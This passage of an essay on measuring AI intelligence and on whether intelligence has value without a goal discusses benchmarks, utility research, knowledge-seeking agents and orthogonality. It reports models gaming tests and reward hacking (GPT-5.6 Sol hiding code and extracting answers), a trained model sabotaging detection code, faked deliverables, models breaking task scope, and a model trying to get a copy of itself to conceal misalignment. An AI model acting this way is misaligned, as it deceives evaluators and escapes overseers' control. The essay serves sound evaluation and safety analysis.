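More recent results mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Elo ratings, also used in chess, rest on the same formula as the reward model but use a different scale. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal successor to the test. That gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

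Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests AI systems on 240 projects that clients paid freelancers on Upwork to do, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and music. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

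When the index came out, the best agent managed 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project, while the new ones had up to 24 hours, more professional software and a second agent that criticised drafts. But Opus 4.8 also had these advantages and scored only about half as much as Fable 5, so the model matters a great deal too. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.)

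The automation rate counts every project equally, regardless of cost. The average project cost $632.60, but half cost $200 or less. A model that succeeded only at the cheap projects could automate a fair share of them all and earn very little of the money, so Scale AI also reports the dollars each model would have earned.

### What the paid tasks leave out

Both tests give the agent a written brief and the files it needs, then grade one set of results. The client never answers a question, changes her mind or sends a draft back. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, rather than that machines take over whole jobs. The RLI also leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and anything whose value takes a long time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking.

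This omission matters more here than it would in a test of pure skill, because finding out what the client wants is a large part of many jobs. In these tests, the agent is given most of that information before it starts. The booking assistant would have only the easy part of its job left if every traveller began by stating all her preferences, including her dislike of early flights.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tried to make the work more realistic with GDPx, a test released on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes its finance example, in which a fund is buying most of a snack company and the agent has to find the facts it needs among about 2,000 files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with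 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law.

That 12% isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 74%, because the tasks differ in much more than messiness. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, and its tasks come from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so gain from showing that models still have much to learn. Even so, models that do very well with a complete brief do much worse on long jobs where they must find their own information.

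SemiAnalysis also criticised the grading in GDPval. Human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of its tasks. Professionals can disagree about which quote is better, so we can't expect one score to reflect what every client wants.

### A system its users can rely on

Benthall and Clark think general tests are the wrong way to judge an agent that works inside a business. They define agentic AI as a way to deliver software that takes several steps by itself within a company's processes. Such a system succeeds if it meets the needs of its users and of its "principals", the people it is supposed to benefit most.

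They give several reasons why a good general model isn't enough:

1. Errors add up. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly about 66% of the time.
2. The model's training data doesn't include the company's private information, such as which hotels its staff may use.
3. Whoever builds the application may not know enough about the model, which its maker can change at any time, or about what the principals need.
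4. The principals need reason to trust the system for their own job, and the model's maker can offer only general assurances.

The first reason assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. An agent that checks its work after every step can do much better than 66%, and one whose first mistake causes errors in all its later steps can do worse. The other three reasons are more reliable, because even a stronger model can't apply a hotel policy that nobody has given it.

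Benthall and Clark recommend describing everyone the system affects, turning the principals' aims into measurable objectives, and then assuming that the system will pursue those objectives very effectively. The designers should look for perverse results and add limits to prevent them. In the booking example, they would notice flight D, which costs €40 and almost always arrives late, before anyone bought a ticket. Benthall and Clark argue that once the objectives are clear, a small and simple program will often do the job as well as a language model.

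They were rather pessimistic about language models, partly because of weaknesses in the models of 2025, and that part of their case is now out of date. Their main argument doesn't depend on it. But "meets its users' needs" is a complete standard only when users and principals want the same thing. If an airline runs the assistant, the airline is the principal and the traveller is the user, and the airline may not want her to hear about a rival's cheaper flight.

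### One model, three scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced the problem of whose goal counts when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon" by estimating how long skilled people need for various software tasks and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this isn't the time the model itself spends working. A model with a ten-hour horizon could finish a ten-hour task in ten minutes.

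GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those runs:

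| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6's score is more than twenty times higher. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

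The highest figure measures how well the model gets a pass from the scoring program, and the lowest measures how well it does the tasks the way METR wanted. If we define intelligence as success at goals, we have to say which goal we mean before we can choose between these figures. Even then, a run that failed because the model cheated doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the task honestly, since it may have cheated only because that was easier.

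METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of competing models. Some of those test results came from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI reviewed the post for confidential material and that this didn't change METR's conclusions.

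GDPx has a less obvious version of the same problem. SemiAnalysis believes safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the cyber security, biology and alignment tasks, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. A client with a legitimate biology project would consider a refusal a failure, but a company that doesn't want its model to help with biological weapons may have intended it.

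### Passing without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat when honest success is impossible, which METR's tests can't show because they weren't designed to make models cheat. It takes coding problems from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. On one set of these problems, based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

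GPT-5 may not have valued passing tests above everything else. A programmer whose instructions contradict the tests might also assume that the instructions are out of date. The study also found that the wording of the prompt had a large effect on cheating, and METR likewise suspects that its prompts and task instructions influenced the rates it observed. So the request can change which of the goals from training a model acts on.

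In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to fool coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

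The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt saying that the tricks were acceptable. The model cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Both models earned their rewards the same way, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. What a model learns from a reward apparently depends on whether the behaviour looks like obedience or rule-breaking. But the researchers had deliberately taught the model the tricks, so the 12% doesn't measure how common sabotage is in ordinary products.

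An automatic judge can reward fakes too. One RLI project asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and produced the attractive picture with an image generator. A person who opens the 3D file sees the trick at once. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the whole index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still help researchers follow progress. Using it as a training reward would be much more dangerous, because a model could raise its score by producing more convincing fakes.

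Some failures are more about what a model was permitted to do than about the quality of its result. According to Tamindir, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cyber security trials in GDPx. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions and systems that its task allowed.

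A booking assistant with this fault might find the ideal flight but pay for it with a card the traveller had told it not to use. The assistant would do very well if judged by the flight's price and punctuality, but the traveller still wouldn't want to use it again. Similarly, OpenAI could have called GPT-6.1 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor and still had good reason to hold back its release.

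OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, so the public line skipped a version. The launch comparisons IBTimes UK reports cover professional tasks, coding and cost, but not whether the new model stays within its scope.

A drop in observed misbehaviour may not mean that the problem has gone away. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, but would worry that a later model with far fewer of them had learned to avoid detection.

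### Whether models have utilities of their own

Training might produce something that works like a utility function in a language model, even if nobody writes one into it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by having 23 models choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, 10 times in each order, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

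Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about roughly 9,000 of them and fitted utilities to the answers. Their formula resembles Bradley and Terry's, but each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If one outcome has an average of 0.9, another has 0.3, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 73% of the time.

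The researchers then used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a dummy that answered at random. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer circular preferences like the one that cost Bales's agent three pence. When the options were gambles, they also came closer to valuing each gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

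The consistency is a real finding about how these models answer such questions, because the list of outcomes was fixed before the models answered and the random dummy failed the test. It goes beyond the empty claim that every behaviour maximises something.

A forced choice leaves no room for having no view, so it can't show whether a model's preferences are complete in the sense that von Neumann and Morgenstern required. The traveller would also have to pick a letter if someone asked her to choose between her sister's dinner and her son's play. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all the options once its answers were averaged over both orders. The researchers treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as evidence of completeness, but it may partly show that larger models answer more consistently when the order of the options is swapped.

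In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability in the cultural values that language models express in surveys. The answers changed with the format of the questions, a model's values on some topics didn't predict its values on others, and steering the models with prompts had erratic effects. They studied different questions, so their results don't refute the 92% figure, but the results do make it risky to read one set of answers as a model's lasting values.

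Choosing a letter is also very different from acting. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions too, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. Larger models gave that answer more often. But a small Llama model that they studied closely scored only 36.6% on this measure, so its utilities were a poor predictor of its free responses.

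The researchers then retrained that model to copy the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They present this as a way to control a model's values. Different large models had similar utilities, which the researchers suspect is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, the utilities are a model's own in the sense that nobody chose them, but the model learned them from text that people wrote.

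In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. They tested each model on the parts of a task separately, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that estimate with its actual performance.

Suppose the booking assistant can get a complete list of flights 90% of the time and, given a complete list, can pick the best flight 90% of the time. It should then find the best flight in about 81% of cases. If it does so in only 60%, something other than a lack of skill explains the difference. Perhaps it stops after the first page of results.

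Most of the models in the study fell short in this way, fairly consistently from task to task, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. The study separates being able to reach a goal from pursuing it, while a plain success rate combines the two. However, it covers only models of early 2025 and simple tasks such as stacking blocks. It also takes the goal from the researchers' prompt, so a model that ignored the blocks because it was pursuing something else would get a low score.

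## Whether intelligence has value without a specified goal

A model that can stack blocks but never does has an ability that is of no use to anyone. Legg and Hutter consider a more extreme case, an agent that has no objective or no desire to affect its environment. They allow that such an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, "of no practical consequence". They therefore define the kind of intelligence that appears when an agent actively pursues an objective.

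That is a sensible way to pick a subject to study. It is easy to read it as a stronger claim, though, that intelligence without an objective is worthless. The argument would go like this:

1. An agent with no objective never uses its intelligence on its environment.
2. So nobody can observe its intelligence, and it has no practical consequences.
3. So its intelligence is worth nothing.

Legg and Hutter assert only the first two steps, and the third doesn't follow from them. It matters whether a paralysed patient who can't signal is in agony or at peace, even if nobody can tell which. The lack of practical consequences seems more relevant, but it makes something worthless only if all value comes from practical consequences. The argument was supposed to show that, so it can't assume it.

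### The case for purely instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value. Someone who thinks intelligence has only instrumental value sees it as a bit like money, useful for nearly any goal but pointless without one.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires that an agent can use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. They discuss a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They suggest that information nobody can use is merely "data".

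The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument about what information is worth to a decision-maker. In 1967, he proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931.

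Suppose a woman can choose a safe option that yields 4 or a risky one that yields 10 or −10 at even odds. The risky option is worth 0 on average, so she takes the 4. Now suppose she can find out the result of the risky option before choosing. Half the time she learns that it yields 10 and takes it; otherwise she takes the safe 4. Her expected payoff rises from 4 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the information is worth 3 to her.

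The general statement is

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_{e} P(e)\, EU(a \mid e)$$

where $e$ runs over the things she might learn and $a$ over her options. On the left she picks the best option for each thing she might learn. On the right she has to pick one option for all of them. She could always ignore what she learned and make the same choice anyway, so the left side can't be smaller.

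If the safe option paid 12, she would take it whatever she learned, and the information would be worth nothing. Unreliable information can also be worthless if it isn't accurate enough to change her decision. When a tip that is right 70% of the time is favourable, it raises the value of the risky option to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which only equals the safe option. A tip that is right 80% of the time raises it to 6, and her overall expected payoff to 5.

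Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its presuppositions. The evidence has to be free in every sense, and looking at it must not affect whether an agent's options succeed. If someone offering her a risky deal withdraws it when he catches her checking, she may do better not to look. Where these conditions hold, the argument makes the instrumental view precise by showing that information is worth exactly as much as it improves her choices. Good's proof covers evidence, not thinking, but working out a plan's consequences can help in a similar way by revealing that another option is better.

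### A silent mathematician, a bored child and the prime numbers

Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning. A mathematician who solves famous problems in her head but never speaks, writes or acts on her solutions would score the same on their measure as any other agent that sits still, because her capacities have no effect.

The instrumental view can still give her ability some value if she might change her mind. If there is a 1% chance that someone will persuade her to talk, and her proofs would then be worth €1 million, her ability is worth €10,000 today, just as a fire extinguisher is worth having even if there is never a fire. But if she is certain never to talk, the instrumental view implies that a lifetime of discovery is worth no more than a blank mind, apart from any pleasure she got from it. Many people find this hard to accept.

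Perhaps some minds don't have goals in the usual sense. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, mentions the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* and wonders whether a fixation on reward is a habit of early minds living with scarcity. He admits this is speculation. If he is right, Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't fit such minds, but we still wouldn't know whether their intelligence has value.

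The second case is a child who solves puzzles without caring about them. A psychologist gives her a page of Raven's progressive matrices, in which she picks the picture that continues a pattern of shapes. She is bored throughout but gets them all right. If she had left the page blank, she would have scored zero, even though her ability would have been the same. We could say that her goal is to finish and go outside, or that the goal belongs to the psychologist, but neither goal explains why her ability is valuable. It is valuable mostly because she will use it later, for purposes that neither of them can name yet.

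Research often proves useful in ways that nobody foresaw. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years with hardly any practical use in mind, and since the 1970s engineers have used them to protect messages and payments. Good's argument can in principle account for the value of such research. If a result has one chance in a thousand of improving a decision by €10 million, it is worth €10,000 in advance. But this calculation requires a list of possible decisions with a probability for each, and ancient mathematicians could not have known to include online payments.

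The examples of the child and the prime numbers show that intelligence can be useful when nobody has specified a goal for it in advance. People still had goals, though. The mathematicians wanted to answer their questions, and the engineers wanted secure payments. Both examples are therefore compatible with the view that intelligence is valuable only as a means, and are a problem only for the stricter claim that somebody must specify the goal first.

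### Agents that only want to know

Several AI theorists have designed ideal agents that don't need anyone to set them a task. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau notes that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its tasks by giving it rewards, and adds in a journal version that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The knowledge-seeking agent has no teacher and tries to explore its whole world as well as possible. Orseau proves that, for certain ways of weighing the near future against the distant future, it eventually does so, whereas AIXI can settle into behaviour that isn't the best for its own goal.

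An agent like this needs some way to tell knowledge from noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define a version called KL-KSA for worlds that involve chance. The "KL" refers to a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved:

$$G = \sum_{\nu} w'(\nu)\,\log_2 \frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over the agent's hypotheses about its world, and $w(\nu)$ and $w'(\nu)$ are the probabilities the agent assigns to $\nu$ before and after an observation.

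Suppose the agent has two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers these equally likely. It can't predict how the fair coin will land, but the result doesn't change the probability it gives any hypothesis, so every toss is worth 0 bits. The first toss of the trick coin raises the probability of one hypothesis from 50% to 100% and is worth $\log_2 (1/0.5) = 1$ bit. Later tosses are worth nothing, so the agent looks for information elsewhere. An agent that wanted surprises instead of knowledge would toss the fair coin forever.

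The agent also avoids traps it could never get out of, since a trap would usually end its chances of learning anything else. Orseau and colleagues show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. For instance, after one toss of the trick coin, it knows how the next toss would land without making it.

KL-KSA has a goal, because its designers gave it a number to maximise. But they didn't have to say what the knowledge was for, and nobody has to reward the agent along the way. It fits the case of the prime numbers quite well. However, its discoveries may not be useful to us. If the agent could gain the same number of bits from a wallpaper pattern and a cancer cell, it would value them equally. It would also take apart a working life-support machine if that was the quickest way to find out how the machine worked.

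### Finding the exit without looking for it

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the related idea that searching for something new can work better than searching for what you want. They were worried about what evolutionary computing researchers call deception, where getting closer to a goal leads to a dead end. Their example is the woven finger trap. The obvious way to free your fingers is to pull them apart, but that tightens the trap, so you have to push them together first.

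Their main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The program tested many networks, let the highest-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, and repeated this up to 250,000 evaluations. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways to score a network:

- Fitness: the closer the robot finished to the goal, the higher the score.
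- Novelty: the further it finished from the places where other robots had finished, the higher the score.
- Random: the score had nothing to do with what the robot did.

The novelty score of a robot that ends at $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current robots and an archive of unusual earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

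This formula doesn't include the goal. If a hundred robots have already got stuck in the same corner, another that gets stuck there scores almost nothing, while one that finishes in an empty corridor scores well even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
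| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for fitness-based search. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it, so rewarding closeness was no better than rewarding robots at random. In a second experiment, novelty search produced networks that made a simulated two-legged robot walk significantly further than networks selected for distance did.

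The obvious reply is that the experimenters had a goal the whole time. They counted a run as solved when a robot finished within five units of the exit, and the program had to check for this so that it could stop. They also chose to compare robots by where they finished, because the aim in a maze was to reach a certain place. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The robot also had sensors that pointed towards the exit.

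Lehman and Stanley would accept most of this. They present novelty search as a way of solving problems, and say that the measure of novelty has to suit the task. Their result shows that a goal can be a good test of the finished product even when it guides the search badly. It doesn't show that a search has value without any goal to judge it by.

The maze without its outer walls supports this reading. A robot there could always do something new by wandering off into the empty space outside, so most of the novelty had nothing to do with mazes. The walls of the closed maze had limited the robots to behaviour that was likely to be useful.

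One could also blame the fitness score instead of the goal, since a score based on distance along the corridors, rather than through the walls, wouldn't have misdirected the search. But to calculate that distance, a designer must already know the way out, and researchers don't know the route to a discovery in advance. For example, a funding agency that had paid only for mathematics that looked close to an application would probably not have paid for research on prime numbers.

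### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

In all these examples, an agent either has a goal or gets one from somebody else. But people also use their intelligence to decide what to aim for, and Weinbaum and Veitas count even forming goals as intelligent. If choosing goals well is part of intelligence, intelligence is useful before anyone has specified a goal.

This would conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, a brilliant mind could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other.

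Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to achieve a given goal. General intelligence, the kind humans have, can also consider whether the goal is a good one. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which battles are worth fighting and may choose to lose one to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game.

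Müller and Cannon bring this up because of a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

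To support this, they imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the usual story, it can work out that it would win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Yet it supposedly can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. A program that thinks only about moves on the board is harmless. They ask why a program that can think beyond the game, about banks and off switches, can't also question its goal.

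In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a machine can reconsider its goal but would usually have no reason to change it. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and it doesn't switch because that would lead to fewer of them. It would change its goal only in unusual cases, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy it unless it switches and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Even then, it would be switching for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

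He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but an intelligent person won't believe it. The Go program can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, the thought is false and the program will reject it. If utility is measured by human suffering or by breaking the Ten Commandments, the program may conclude that the thought is true and not care.

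Häggström is right about an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, though partly by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström replied that a machine that switched goals for that reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible.

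He also says that his argument fails if three disputed claims are all true: that some moral facts are objective, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, the outcome might not be good for us. If the objectively right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, a machine that discovered this might convert us into something that feels more pleasure for the same amount of matter.

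Both sides think a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but they disagree about whether some goals really are better than others. If some are, recognizing the better ones is an intellectual achievement like any other. Otherwise, the machine can only compare goals by the one it already has.

People, however, rarely have one fixed goal, and Häggström himself says it is debatable whether we have final goals at all. He suggests that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. If so, intelligence can help us work out what we want, even if there are no objective moral facts. The traveller who can't choose between her sister and the school play has two conflicting aims and no way to weigh them against each other. Thinking it over might show her that her sister will visit next month anyway, or that she would regret missing the play for years. She would then have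 a clearer goal, and her intelligence would have helped her form it as well as pursue it.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't exclude this, because it claims only that high intelligence can be combined with strange goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then write as though they had shown that such combinations are likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments justify. The goals that intelligent systems end up with depend on how people build them.

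### Understanding for its own sake

The silent mathematician is still a problem for the instrumental view. Some philosophers would say her understanding is valuable for its own sake, so her life of discovery was worth something even though nothing came of it.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) distinguishes the pragmatic value of information, the subject of Good's argument, from its epistemic value. One common measure of epistemic value is how close someone's beliefs are to the truth. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a distant star has a planet, and it does. On a standard scoring rule, her error is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. An observation that settles the question reduces the error to zero. If nothing she will ever do depends on the planet, the observation has no pragmatic value, but it still makes her beliefs more accurate.

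The score shows that we can measure accuracy without mentioning any decision, but not that accuracy is worth having for its own sake. The main argument that understanding is worth having for its own sake compares lives that differ only in understanding. Suppose Nora understands why a proof works, while Tom reads the same result from a reliable machine and has no idea why it is true. They use it equally well and are equally happy. If we would still rather be Nora, we seem to value understanding for itself. Defenders add that not everything can be valuable only as a means to something else. If pleasure can be worth having for its own sake, it isn't clear why understanding can't be.

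One good objection is that our preference for Nora's life may really be a preference for pleasure, since it is hard to imagine her understanding without the pleasure that usually comes with it. Another, suggested by Good's argument, is that the preference may have evolved because knowledge is usually useful. Animals that collected free information usually made better choices, so a general taste for knowledge would have helped our ancestors, and we would feel it even when the knowledge is useless. But there is a similar evolutionary explanation for why we love our children, and hardly anyone concludes that children matter only as a means.

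Another objection is that much knowledge seems worthless. Counting the grains of sand on a beach could improve someone's accuracy as much as learning about the planet, but nobody thinks they should spend a year on it. Defenders can answer that understanding means seeing how things fit together, and that a count of sand grains connects to little else. This is a good answer, but it gives up accuracy as the measure. Defenders then need to say which connections are worth seeing, and they usually pick the ones people care about.

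The case for final value seems slightly stronger, mainly because the comparison of Nora and Tom remains somewhat persuasive even after we try to explain it away. But even if understanding is valuable in itself, intelligence might be only a means of getting it, much as good eyesight is a means of seeing a painting. For intelligence to have final value too, working out the proof would have to be valuable apart from the understanding it brings.

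If Nora values understanding for its own sake, then understanding is her goal under the definition of a goal as an outcome that counts as success, and her intelligence serves that goal. But if everything worth having for its own sake counts as a goal, no example could show intelligence having value without one. Someone can also have a goal that nobody specified. A person can become absorbed in a proof without first deciding that she wants to understand it.

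None of this establishes whether a machine's knowledge has final value. KL-KSA might end up with a nearly perfect model of its world. A very good library might also contain such a model, but few people would say that this makes the library better off. People who value understanding for its own sake normally mean understanding by somebody, and it is unclear whether KL-KSA would count as somebody.

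### When the goal is bad

Serving a specified goal doesn't guarantee that intelligence is worth having either. Good argued that free information is never bad for the agent who gets it, judged by that agent's own utilities, but his argument doesn't cover its effects on others.

The woman could instead be a burglar, with the same numbers as before. She can steal some bicycles, for a payoff of 4, or break into a house, for a payoff of 10 if the owners are away and −10 if they are at home and she gets caught. Without more information, she steals the bicycles. If she can find out whether the owners are away, her expected payoff rises from 4 to 7. If the victims lose whatever she gains, their expected loss also rises from 4 to 7, so the information is worth 3 to her and −3 to them.

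A better plan, a better memory or a quicker mind could help a criminal do more harm, in which case her intelligence has negative value. We would prefer her to be less intelligent, or at least less well informed. More intelligence can also do harm that nobody intends, as when the booking assistant searched better for the wrong objective and left the traveller with a worse flight. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument that AI could end humanity, but they also warn that very capable instrumental AI could do serious damage if "designed or used badly".

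More intelligence doesn't always make a bad agent more harmful. A clever enough burglar may realise that an honest job pays better. If Müller and Cannon are right about general intelligence, she may even come to see that burglary is wrong. But if she changes jobs only for the money, her goal hasn't changed, and she will go back to burglary as soon as it pays more.
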